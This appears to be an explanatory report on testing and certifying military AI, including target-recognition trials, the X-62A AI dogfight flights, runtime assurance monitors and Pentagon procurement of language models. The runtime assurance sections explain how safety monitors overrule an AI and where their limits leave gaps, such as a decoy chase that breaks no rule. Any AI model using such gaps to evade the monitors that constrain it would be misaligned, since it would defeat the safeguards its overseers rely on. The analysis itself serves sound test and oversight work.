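These figures are only a guide, because testers cannot estimate the effect of fog on the error rate if the software makes no errors. They can learn more from each trial by recording the distance at which the software first identifies the vehicle. If that distance falls from 900 metres in clear weather to 250 metres in fog, they know the software is close to its limit even though it passed every trial.

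The main risk is that two conditions together may lower performance by more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the software identifies 99% of hostile vehicles in clear weather without jamming. Fog alone lowers the rate by two percentage points and jamming alone by one, so the simple model predicts 96% with both, which is enough to pass. But in fog the software may rely more on the radio feed to work out which vehicles are friendly, and jamming cuts off that feed, so the true rate might be 80%.

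Testers can catch this if they spread the trials over all 24 combinations. With 413 trials, each combination gets about 17. The model predicts fewer than one error in those 17 trials, while a true success rate of 80% would produce about three. If testers see that many errors in fog with jamming, they could run more trials under those conditions.

Combinatorial testing, one of the techniques the manual lists, saves trials by leaving out some combinations. Testers could choose 12 of the 24 so that every pair of conditions still occurs together at least once, which would take 708 trials at 59 per combination. This approach is good at finding faults that depend on one or two conditions, but it can miss a fault that appears only in a town, in fog and under jamming if testers left out that combination.

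The September guidebook also recommends sequential testing, in which testers use early results to decide what to do next. If the software misses five of the first ten tanks in fog, they can stop and return it to the developer without running the other 49 trials.

### Simulation

A simulator could run all 6,408 encounters overnight and repeat them for every new version of the software. It could also try conditions that are rare or dangerous on a test range. The September guidebook recommends running the car's actual software in the simulator. It also recommends using a government-owned simulator, so that the developer's interests do not shape the results. It treats simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement. The manual requires testers to validate any simulation they use as evidence.

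Validating the simulator requires live trials. Suppose the simulator predicts that the software will identify 98% of hostile vehicles in a foggy forest. Testers run 20 live encounters there and reject the prediction if the software makes three or more errors. If the prediction is right, they have less than a 1% chance of rejecting it by mistake. But if the simulated fog is too thin and the true rate is 85%, they have about a 40% chance of accepting the wrong prediction.

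A successful check in a foggy forest also does not validate how the simulator models rain or jamming. Testers must either assume that the simulator is equally good in the conditions they did not check or run live trials in those too. They can probably use the simulator best by finding the combinations where the software seems weakest and concentrating live trials there. But if the simulator makes a difficult combination look easy, they will run few live trials where they need them most.

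### Certifying one task at a time

The September guidebook describes task-based certification, in which officials approve a system for particular tasks and add others as it improves. Armed forces already qualify people this way, for example by approving a new driver for daytime roads before night convoys. If the car's software passed in deserts and farmland but failed in forests and towns, the Army could use the car in the first two terrains while the developer worked on the others. The rewritten requirement allows this because it bans the car only from the combinations in which the software fails.

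A limited certificate is more accurate than a general one, and soldiers get a useful machine sooner. But someone has to enforce the limits. A convoy may set out in clear weather and run into fog two hours later, and the enemy may start jamming at any time. The car would have to detect that it had left its certified conditions, perhaps with a separate monitor like those discussed in the next section, or the convoy's commander would have to notice. Testers would need to check that safeguard too.

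Certifying each combination separately also gives the software many chances to pass by luck. If its true success rate were just under 95% in every combination, it should receive no certificates, but it would have almost a 5% chance of passing in each. Across 24 combinations, it would receive about one certificate on average. To keep the chance of even one undeserved certificate to 5%, testers would need 121 error-free trials per combination instead of 59, or 2,904 trials with hostile vehicles alone.

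The guidebook acknowledges that realistic scenarios are expensive to develop and that judging a complex task can be subjective. For example, the task "leads a convoy safely" is as vague as the original requirement until someone defines "safely". The method also assumes that the system will keep improving, and the guidebook advises officials to let certification standards change with the technology. Changing a standard is sensible when testers find a better measure, but the certificate should record which version the car met.

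### What a software programme would find in the rules

The scout car's software might follow the Software Acquisition Pathway instead of the route used for a truck or an aircraft. The pathway lets programmes plan briefly and then deliver software in frequent updates. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether the pathway's rules give a programme office enough guidance to buy AI.

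They invented two programmes and took both through the pathway's planning phase. One was an AI system that combined images, radar and intelligence reports to recommend targets to a human operator. The other was conventional software that calculated fuel-efficient flight routes. For five areas of concern, they rated the guidance as explicit, partial or absent:

| Area | Rating for the targeting AI | Main gap |
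|---|---|---|
| Testing and assurance | Explicit | The AI-specific advice is in supplementary guidance |
| Data and data rights | Partial | No minimum content for records of where data came from or how well people labelled it |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data and model |
| Support after fielding | Partial | No clear trigger for retraining or renewed approval |
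| Human oversight | Partial | No dedicated document or review |

The top rating for testing depends on supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO. Lugo and Davis found the pathway's core rules "less specific on AI-tailored acceptance logic", such as how to set a pass mark for software whose behaviour varies, or how to describe the conditions in which it works. The CDAO guidance supplied this detail. A programme office that did not know about the guidance might test the targeting AI like the route planner, by checking that a fixed set of inputs produced the expected outputs. That works for the route planner because the same inputs always give the same route and engineers can follow the calculation.

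A rule is rated "explicit" if it gives a direct instruction, such as "define acceptable performance", even if it sets no threshold. The scout car's managers could follow that instruction by choosing 95%, 80% or any other figure.

The study has limits. Only one of the two researchers assigned the ratings, because he had the acquisition experience, so there was no second set to compare them with. The researchers invented the scenarios, and real offices may know the supplementary guidance well. The list of 20 governing documents also left out manual 5000.101 and both guidebooks, although all three existed when the researchers compiled it in November 2025.

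Including the manual might have raised some of the partial ratings. It requires programmes to document how they collected and processed their data, and to define what will trigger new operational testing after fielding. These requirements address two of the gaps in the table, at least for operational testing. But the omission fits the researchers' broader complaint that AI guidance is scattered over too many documents. They recommend creating a separate branch of the pathway for AI and writing the necessary content into the planning documents that every programme must already produce.

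### Would a readiness scale help?

A readiness scale could put much of this into a single number. The Pentagon already rates the maturity of technologies on a scale from one to nine, and managers like such scales because they can compare very different programmes. Suppose officials proposed a five-level scale for AI, and the Army required the scout car's software to reach level 4. The names of the levels might sound clear, but they would mean little without the evidence in the last column:

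| Level | Name | Evidence that the scout car might need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Experimental | The software runs on recorded video |
| 2 | Functional | It meets all three thresholds on pictures the developer has never seen |
| 3 | Robust | It meets them in live trials in all four terrains, in clear weather without jamming |
| 4 | Dependable | It meets them in all 24 combinations |
| 5 | Mission-ready | Soldiers complete convoy missions with the car in an operational test |

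If the scale consisted only of the names of its levels, the Army would have replaced one undefined word, "reliably", with five. Officials would argue about whether the software was "robust" or "dependable", and a contractor could claim the higher level based on a good demonstration.

Attaching the evidence makes the scale more useful but also specific to the scout car. Reaching level 3 would take 1,068 error-free trials under the requirement's three thresholds. A logistics program at level 3 would have passed an entirely different test, so a manager could infer little from the shared level about which of the two was more reliable.

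A single scale also ranks systems in one order, even when they have different strengths. One version of the car's software might work in fog but fail under jamming, while another might work under jamming but fail in fog. Both would be at level 3, but a commander with a foggy route and no jammers nearby should choose the first. To make that choice, the commander needs the results for each combination of conditions.

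## Autonomous combat aircraft: measuring pilots' trust and limiting the machine

The scout car would need a safeguard that detects when it has left its certified conditions. The US Air Force has flown such a safeguard on an AI-controlled F-16 fighter. Many of those flights were for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began in 2019. It aimed to increase "warfighter trust in autonomous combat technology", according to DARPA's *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019).

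DARPA chose dogfighting (close-range combat between aircraft) because it has a clear objective and a measurable result. The agency expected AI to take over the manoeuvring so that the pilot could direct the wider battle. In August 2020 an AI beat an F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. But pilots would hand over control in a real fight only if they trusted the AI, so ACE also paid for research into measuring that trust.

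### Measuring trust in the cockpit

The University of Iowa fitted L-29 training jets with sensors to record pilots' physical reactions. TWZ's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA’s Virtual Dogfights* describes how a safety pilot in the front seat moved the controls according to the AI's decisions, so researchers could study pilots in a real aircraft before letting the AI fly it directly.

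In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) tested nine pilots in nine live-flight dogfight scenarios. Each pilot carried out a mission management task while monitoring the AI. A pilot who doesn't trust the AI is likely to keep checking what the aircraft is doing instead of concentrating on the mission. The researchers tracked the pilots' eye movements and measured their mental workload and their performance on the mission task.

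The researchers found three possible indicators of trust that a computer could calculate during the flight: how often pilots disengaged the AI, how much they cross-checked it, and how hard they were working mentally. They used traditional questionnaires to validate these indicators. They did not assess whether each pilot's trust was appropriate, too high or too low, and left that for later work.

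In *Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario* (2024), Lyons, Highland and colleagues asked six students at the Air Force Test Pilot School to rate the AI's behaviour. A human pilot followed the AI's directions against easy, medium and hard opponents, and the ratings varied with the difficulty. The mix of opponents could therefore determine the average score, as the mix of soldiers could in the Army's headset surveys. Trainee test pilots are also not the "typical military users" whom the law requires for an operational test.

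### Why more trust is the wrong target

DARPA had a practical reason to increase trust. General Mark Kelly, the recently retired head of Air Combat Command, had warned that fighter pilots would resist autonomous aircraft unless they were satisfied it was safe to fly with them.

But trust helps only if the pilot relies on the AI in the right situations. Suppose a pilot flying manually wins 70% of dogfights, whether against one opponent or two. The AI wins 90% of fights against one opponent but only 40% against two, and the two kinds of fight are equally common. Raising the pilot's trust from zero to complete, so that the pilot uses the AI in every fight, would lower the win rate from 70% to 65%. Using the AI only against single opponents would raise it to 80%.

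Researchers call the third pilot's attitude calibrated trust, which means relying on a system as much as its abilities justify. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) uses a definition that compares three probabilities: the AI's real chance of success, the pilot's estimate of that chance, and the pilot's own chance of success. Pilots overtrust the AI if they think it is more likely to succeed than they are when it is less likely, and they undertrust it if they make the opposite mistake.

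This definition exposes a weakness in counting how often pilots disengage the AI:

| | The AI would do better | The pilot would do better |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot leaves the AI in control | Calibrated | Overtrust |
| Pilot takes over | Undertrust | Calibrated |

Suppose two pilots each take over from the AI in five of 20 fights. One takes over in the five fights the AI was about to lose, and the other in five it was about to win. Both pilots have the same disengagement count. To distinguish between the pilots, testers could recreate the moment of each takeover in a simulator, run the rest of the fight many times with the AI flying and with the pilot flying, and compare the results.

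Taylor's company, SoarTech, built displays to help pilots calibrate their trust. Its technology was part of the first phase of ACE, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021). One display showed whether the AI classed its position as offensive or defensive, which pilots found useful. Another estimated the AI's chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. This estimate proved hard to calculate, and a wrong one could mislead the pilot. Testers can check the estimates against results, because the AI should win about 30 of every 40 fights in which the display shows 75%. Taylor also concluded that a good display must sometimes prompt users to trust the system less, which would count as a failure in a programme that measured success by rising trust.

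More recent research, partly funded by ACE, still reported higher trust as an improvement. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system that guided pilots' attention during live combat manoeuvres. With it, pilots performed their other tasks better, had a lower workload and trusted the autonomy more. Better performance and lower workload are clear benefits, but higher trust is a benefit only if the pilots had trusted the autonomy too little before. The autonomous agents in this experiment were also only simulated to be in control.

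### The flights against a crewed F-16

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the Test Pilot School uses to imitate other aircraft. AI flew it against simulated opponents in December 2022 and in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot in September 2023. The Air Force's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) says that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second from colliding.

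The AI had learned to fight by running billions of simulations that rewarded good moves. It consistently beat human pilots there, but the simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe. Engineers added such rules before the live flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The early victories are therefore weak evidence of how well the AI could fight in an aircraft it had to keep intact.

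Officials reported that during the dogfights the AI broke none of the training rules, which set the safety and ethical norms for mock combat, and that the safety pilots on board never had to switch it off. The pilots had not had to take over during the earlier AI flights either. The team made 21 test flights in all, and 21 independent flights without a takeover would show, at 95% confidence, that at least 87% of such flights need none. However, engineers reprogrammed the AI almost daily and changed more than 100,000 lines of code, so each version probably flew only a few times.

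The X-62A also had an automatic safety system, so even when no human took over, the AI may not have stayed within its limits unaided. Kohler does not say how often the system intervened. A useful test report would list these interventions separately for each software version.

### How runtime assurance works

The Air Force let unproven software fly the X-62A because other equipment on the aircraft could overrule it. The aircraft's "safety trips", which date from the 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. If the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disengages the AI, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the Air Force Test Pilot School, said that this made each AI flight no riskier than normal flying in an F-16.

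Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. Its simplest form has three parts besides the AI:

- A **monitor** predicts what the aircraft will do if it follows the AI's next command.
- A **switch** passes the command on if the predicted state is safe and blocks it otherwise.
- A **backup controller** supplies a safe command when the switch blocks the AI.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the switching rule as a formula. If u is the command that reaches the aircraft, then:

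u = the AI's command, if the predicted next state is in the safe set
u = the backup command, otherwise.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a version of this design in which engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the backup controller but not the AI. This helps when developers rewrite the AI every day, because the same three parts can supervise each new version as long as the aircraft and the limits stay the same.

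#### Turning a rule into a number

The monitor can enforce a rule only if someone has expressed it as a calculation. "Do not fly too low" could become h = altitude − 18,700 feet, and the aircraft complies as long as h is zero or more. When there are several rules, the monitor calculates h for each, puts the values on a common scale, and uses the lowest.

The monitor has to act while the whole predicted escape path is still safe, because a diving aircraft takes time to level out. Suppose the floor is 18,700 feet, the jet is at 19,500 feet, and the backup manoeuvre would lose another 900 feet. The jet would drop to 18,600 feet, which is below the floor. A monitor that checked only the current altitude would miss this, because the jet is still 800 feet above the floor.

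A sudden switch to the backup can also ruin a manoeuvre that needed only a small correction. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, instead mixed the pilot's commands with those of the backup, which was a level turn away from the boundary. The backup's share of control is

λ = e^(−βh),

where h is now the smallest margin on the predicted escape path and β sets how sharply the backup takes over. If β were 0.01 per foot, the backup would have 5% of the control with a margin of 300 feet, 37% with 100 feet, and all of it when the margin reached zero.

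#### Fourteen passes with small violations

Singletary and colleagues tested this system on the X-62A in September 2024. It supervised a human pilot rather than an AI, and the pilot deliberately tried to exceed altitude and g-force limits and cross a virtual fence. The team reported success on all 14 test points over five flights. Trying to break the limits was a much better test than ordinary flying, in which the system might never have had to act. Singletary runs a company that is developing the technology for sale, so an independent repeat would be useful.

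The g-force results show why testers need to define a pass precisely. The system never commanded more than the limit of 4 g, but the measured force sometimes exceeded it by a fraction of a g, because the aircraft responded less smoothly than the engineers' simplified model predicted. The system therefore passed if the requirement is "the system shall not command more than 4 g", but failed if it is "the aircraft shall not exceed 4 g". The researchers noted that a safety margin could eliminate the violations. If the overshoot never exceeded half a g, for example, limiting commands to 3.5 g would be enough.

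The tests also showed that because the pilot stayed partly in control, the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, as control shifted back and forth between the pilot and the backup. Giving the backup more authority would smooth the flight but leave the pilot with less. The system also intervened earlier than necessary near the altitude floor.

The mathematical guarantee holds only for the model, which treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind. The guarantee also assumes that a tiny change in the aircraft's state does not abruptly change the pilot's or AI's commands. The monitor enforces only the limits written into it. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and the researchers suggested adding limits on its pitch and its angle to the airflow.

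### Safe flying and good tactics

With runtime assurance, a tester can make a strong claim about flight safety without understanding the AI, but the claim holds only within an operating envelope. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for flight tests of a neural network, assumes good visibility, two aircraft in formation and scenarios that the team has planned and simulated in advance, conditions that an enemy would not keep to.

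The AI's tactical ability is a separate question. Officials cited national security in declining to release the most direct evidence, the number of dogfights it won, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, one of the companies in ACE, said in TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* that its AI pilot wins 99.9% of engagements. Demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence takes 2,995 consecutive wins, the same number as for the driverless truck. A simulator could run that many fights quickly, but the percentage means little unless the company states the opponents, starting positions and weapons.

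Even a published record from the X-62A would have covered only a narrow kind of combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the aircraft had not used real sensors, faced uncooperative enemies or flown missions other than air combat. Testers have since begun to fill these gaps. The X-62A has made 27 autonomous intercepts in which a live infrared sensor gave the AI targeting information, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*. Aerospace America reports that in a separate 2025 project, Test Pilot School students and Lockheed Martin trained AI to evade missiles. They wanted to see whether skills learned in simplified simulations would transfer to the real aircraft.

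A monitor could also enforce some tactical rules, such as blocking a missile launch unless a human had authorised the target, or ordering the aircraft home while it still had enough fuel. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes something similar for cars. It notes that runtime monitors have mainly prevented collisions and other immediate dangers, and suggests also checking whether a command leaves the vehicle able to complete its mission.

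But the monitor can only enforce a rule that it can calculate, and for many tactical decisions no such rule exists. Suppose an AI chases a decoy while enemy bombers escape. This is a serious mistake, but the AI breaks no limit if it stays above the altitude floor, keeps enough fuel and attacks nothing without permission. An engineer could add a rule against chasing decoys, but the monitor would then have to recognise a decoy, which the AI failed to do.

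Runtime assurance also did not solve the certification problem. In April 2024 Colonel James Valpiani, commander of the Test Pilot School, said that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine learning for flight-critical systems. The Air Force could fly the AI as an experiment because a certified aircraft and a human pilot were ready to take over.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

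The Air Force is now buying uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), to fly and fight alongside crewed fighters. Frank Kendall, then Air Force Secretary, said that ACE's success had contributed to his decision to go ahead with them, according to DefenseScoop (2024).

Two collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) designs are in production, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44 Fury. Both first flew in 2025. The Air Force awarded the first production contracts in June 2026 (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). By the end of July, the first Fury built in Ohio had left the production line and General Atomics had begun manufacturing its aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*). In September the Air Force planned a fleet of at least 500 CCAs by 2032, larger than the one it had recently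 announced (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*).

*YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reported in early December that one of General Atomics' test aircraft had launched an air-to-air missile. A test like this can show that the weapon leaves the bay safely, but it provides no evidence about target selection unless the software had to distinguish the target from other aircraft.

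The Air Force buys the autonomy software separately from the aircraft. *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it selected six companies to provide the software. Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* describes a continuing competition with three other firms, which may be a different count of the same contracts. Either way, the Air Force ordered production aircraft while it was still choosing their software. It could end up with finished aircraft before the software is ready, as happened with the F-35.

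Separate contracts for software and aircraft let the Air Force replace poor software without replacing the aircraft. But a test result for one pairing may not apply to another. If the Air Force wanted to use any of six programs on either of the two aircraft, testers would have 12 pairings to check.

CCAs will also need a different backup from the X-62A's. On the California test range, the monitor can stabilise the X-62A and let the safety pilot take over. A CCA has nobody on board, and jamming may cut it off from the pilots it accompanies. Flying straight and level is a reasonable fallback on the range, but near an enemy fighter it could get the aircraft shot down. The Air Force will have to specify what the backup should do in each phase of a mission and test it as carefully as the AI's normal behaviour.

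Testing alone cannot prove a very low accident rate before the aircraft enter service. Dan Javorsek, the first manager of ACE, made this point in *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (2022), citing an estimate that it takes 275 million miles of driving to prove a self-driving car is as safe as a human driver. At the time, the Air Force had one suitable test aircraft and very few flight hours. Javorsek wanted to convert crewed aircraft into test aircraft and measure the hours between disengagements, as car companies measure the miles between them.

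By the same reasoning, showing with 95% confidence that the aircraft crash less than once per 100,000 flight hours would take about 300,000 hours without a crash. If 500 CCAs each flew 200 hours a year, they would need three years to reach that total. The Air Force will therefore have to put the aircraft into service on weaker evidence and keep counting crashes and flight hours afterward.

Directive 3000.09 may require a senior review of a CCA, depending on whether a pilot or the drone selects the targets. A software update could therefore change whether the same aircraft needs a review.

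### Matching a trusted decision-maker

For tactical decisions with no agreed right answer, testers could score the AI by how closely it matches people whose judgment they trust. DARPA's In the Moment programme scored decision systems this way for battlefield triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first.

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) shows how such a test can work. The researchers interviewed triage experts and reviewed earlier studies to choose six attributes that affect decisions: following protocol, fairness, risk aversion, continuing to care for current patients, moral desert (what a patient deserves) and utilitarianism. Each scenario has several possible answers, which the researchers labelled as high or low on an attribute. They gave the model a target, such as high risk aversion, and checked whether it chose the corresponding answer.

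*ALIGN* (2025) describes a case in which a thief and a person who tried to stop the theft are both injured, the thief more seriously. The standard model treated the thief first. After the researchers instructed the model to give great weight to moral desert, it treated the other person first because of their greater "moral merit". The model matched its target, but many medics would consider this decision a serious breach of medical ethics.

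The targets in *DecisionFlow* (2025) include low fairness, and a model that scored 100% on that target would be reliably unfair. A high score therefore shows that developers can steer the model towards chosen values, which is useful, but someone still has to decide whether those values are good.

Requiring a system to decide as a respected medic would is easier to defend than requiring it to have an abstract attribute. A commander may reasonably prefer such a system, and can hold someone responsible for choosing that medic as the model. But experts can share a mistake. If every medic underestimates a certain internal injury, a system that copies them perfectly will underestimate it too, and the same patients will die.

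Easy cases can also inflate the model's measured agreement with the trusted medic. Suppose a test has 100 cases with two options each. The experts agree on 80, and the model gives their answer every time. On the 20 disputed cases, it chooses at random and matches the medic in about half. It scores about 90% overall, although it has learned nothing about how this medic decides the difficult cases. Testers should score the disputed cases separately and compare the model's result with how often other experts match the same medic.

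Where decisions have measurable consequences, testers can also check the consequences. In triage, they could estimate how many patients would survive under each set of choices. For combat aircraft, they could run an AI's decisions and those of experienced pilots through the same simulated battles and compare losses, targets destroyed and attacks on the wrong aircraft. A panel of other pilots could then review a sample of the decisions without knowing which came from the AI. The Air Force might accept the AI only if the panel rejects no more of the AI's decisions than of the pilots', and the AI does at least as well as the pilots on all three measures.

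## Language models on military networks: 30-day deployment, waivers and contract terms

The AI systems in the previous cases had a fixed job, such as finding vehicles in a picture or flying an aircraft. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements for AI with no fixed job. Four American developers of language models, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, could each receive up to $200 million for prototypes. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) quotes the purpose given in contract papers, which is to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Testers cannot set a pass mark for that purpose until someone says which decisions the model will help with.

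Users choose a language model's tasks after the military buys it. Some use it to draft memos. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's model, Claude, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. The command used Claude through Maven, a targeting and intelligence system from the software company Palantir.

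Suppose a battalion uses a language model to condense each night's patrol reports into one page for its intelligence officer. The worst mistake would be leaving out a report of a roadside bomb. Testers could give the model the reports from 299 past nights, each with at least one bomb. If it mentioned every bomb, they would have demonstrated 99% success at 95% confidence, by the formula used for the driverless truck. But that result would be almost no help in judging how well the model would do if the officer asked it to translate a prisoner's letters or rank targets. The Pentagon's AI test manual would not help either, since it excludes generative AI.

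### Four demands in the January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026) set out its approach in an AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January. Four of its demands affect how the department accepts a model:

| Demand | What an official could check | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release | Two dates | Whether the model does any military task well enough |
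| Waive rules that slow AI down | Which rules the department waived | What the skipped tests would have found |
| Use models without limits on lawful military use | The wording of the contract | How often the model is wrong |
| Choose models for their "objectivity" | Nothing, until someone defines it | Depends on the definition |

#### Thirty days

The 30-day target has a measure and a threshold, so it is easy to check. Someone still has to define "deployed", which could mean that ten analysts can use the model on one network or that all three million staff can use it. The target also measures only speed, so a model that leaves half the bombs out of its output could still meet it.

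A month may be long enough for a good test. The driverless truck would need 300 days to make 2,995 trips, but a language model can answer 2,995 questions in hours. Judging the answers takes longer. If an expert needs ten minutes for each, judging them all takes about 500 hours, or roughly a month for three experts. If the model made no mistakes, the test would demonstrate 99.9% success on one task. The department could not test everything its staff might ask this way, but it could test the few tasks where a mistake might kill someone, if experts had written the questions before the model came out.

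Kane and Chaudhry think a rushed evaluation defeats the purpose of fast deployment. Users who discover a model's faults for themselves may learn not to trust it and work around it.

#### The waiver board

The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" the department must eliminate. It requires the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board "with authority to waive non-statutory requirements". In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth says the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

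The board cannot waive the field test that Congress requires for major weapons. But a $200 million agreement for a language model is probably too small to count as a major programme, so most of the testing rules that could apply to it are the department's own. Read literally, the board's waiver authority covers the AI manual's rule that testers must withhold some test data from the developer. It might also cover the directive requiring senior review of autonomous weapons, although that directive has its own waiver procedure.

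Some waivers will be sensible. For example, a second full review may add little if one network's security staff have already approved a piece of software. But the strategy does not require the board to record its reasons, order a substitute test or set an end date when it waives a rule. A live-fire waiver, by contrast, must include a plan for a substitute evaluation. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a 2026 law article, argues that the strategy turns governance from a baseline into an exception that officials can negotiate. The board could answer much of this criticism by publishing a list of the rules it has waived, with a reason and an expiry date for each.

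#### A new meaning for "responsible"

Before 2026, the department used "Responsible AI" to mean putting its 2020 ethical principles into practice. The strategy promises to clarify the term in a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The section requires the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and bars models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful. Officials had 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

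A lawyer can check for that clause in minutes. But the clause describes what the buyer may do with the model, whereas the older principles at least called for testing within "well-defined uses". The strategy did not repeal those principles, but it told the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, to bring existing AI policy into line with the new instructions.

#### Objectivity

The CDAO also had 90 days to create benchmarks for "model objectivity", a term the strategy does not define. For questions with known answers, such as the range of a missile, objectivity could mean accuracy. Political questions have no agreed answers, but testers could check whether a model is even-handed. They could ask it to rate the same budget proposal 200 times, attribute the proposal to Republicans in half the trials and to Democrats in the other half, and require the two average ratings to differ by no more than a set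 amount.

A model could pass that test and still leave out the bomb. The strategy uses the term "primary procurement criterion" for only two things: objectivity and the ability to deploy new models within 30 days. Unless the benchmarks measure accuracy on military tasks, a buyer could apply both criteria without learning whether the model suits the job.

### The case for fielding first

The strategy proposes to measure success through "continuous field experimentation", with feedback "within days not years". This approach has advantages for general-purpose models, because no committee can list everything that three million people will try, and users will find faults that testers would not think of. For many jobs, such as drafting a memo, the user can easily check the result.

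Delay has disadvantages too. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports one official's estimate that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. This is only one person's estimate, but even a much smaller gain would be useful. Old models may also be less safe than new ones. Suppose the battalion's current model leaves out a bomb on 2% of nights and a new one does so on 1%. If 100 battalions had to wait six months for the new model, their reports would leave out about 180 more bombs than if they had switched immediately.

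However, someone has to test both models on the same reports to know whether the new one is better. Users' complaints are a poor substitute because people report only the mistakes they notice. Suppose the model writes 10,000 summaries a month and 300 contain a serious mistake. Half of these mistakes are visible, such as a garbled place name, and officers report 90% of them. The other half are omissions, and officers notice and report only 10% of those, so they report 150 mistakes in all. The next version makes 50 visible mistakes and 300 omissions. At the same reporting rates, officers report 75 mistakes, half as many as before, even though the total number of serious mistakes has risen from 300 to 350.

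The department could correct for this by having analysts check a random sample of summaries against the original reports every month. The strategy instead requires the CDAO to create measures of "usage and mission impact", which will largely determine what the department funds. Usage shows people are willing to rely on a model, as the Army's surveys did for its headset. "Mission impact" could measure performance, but someone has to define it for each mission.

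The strategy also set up seven "pace-setting projects" and gave them six months to show initial results to users. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed this deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. Without those results, outsiders cannot judge how well the faster method works.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The demand for unrestricted lawful use led to a public break between the Pentagon and Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could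 not see what the military typed into the model.

In autumn 2025, officials told Anthropic to replace its limits with permission for "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept two, on surveillance and on weapons. It argued that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that the company based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail. Anthropic also said that dropping the two limits would contradict its founding purpose.

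Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. It refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive military systems.

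Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, set out the government's case in a four-page memo. He wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate and hard to inspect, and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also objected to terms that restricted the department more than the law did. He later told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said officials would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to its limits. If they proposed this, his objection is strong, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a company's permission. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

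Thayer (2026) makes a similar case for the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of technology that a mission depends on. Anthropic's lawyer replied in the appeals court that the government could simply decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

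#### Two laws and two rulings

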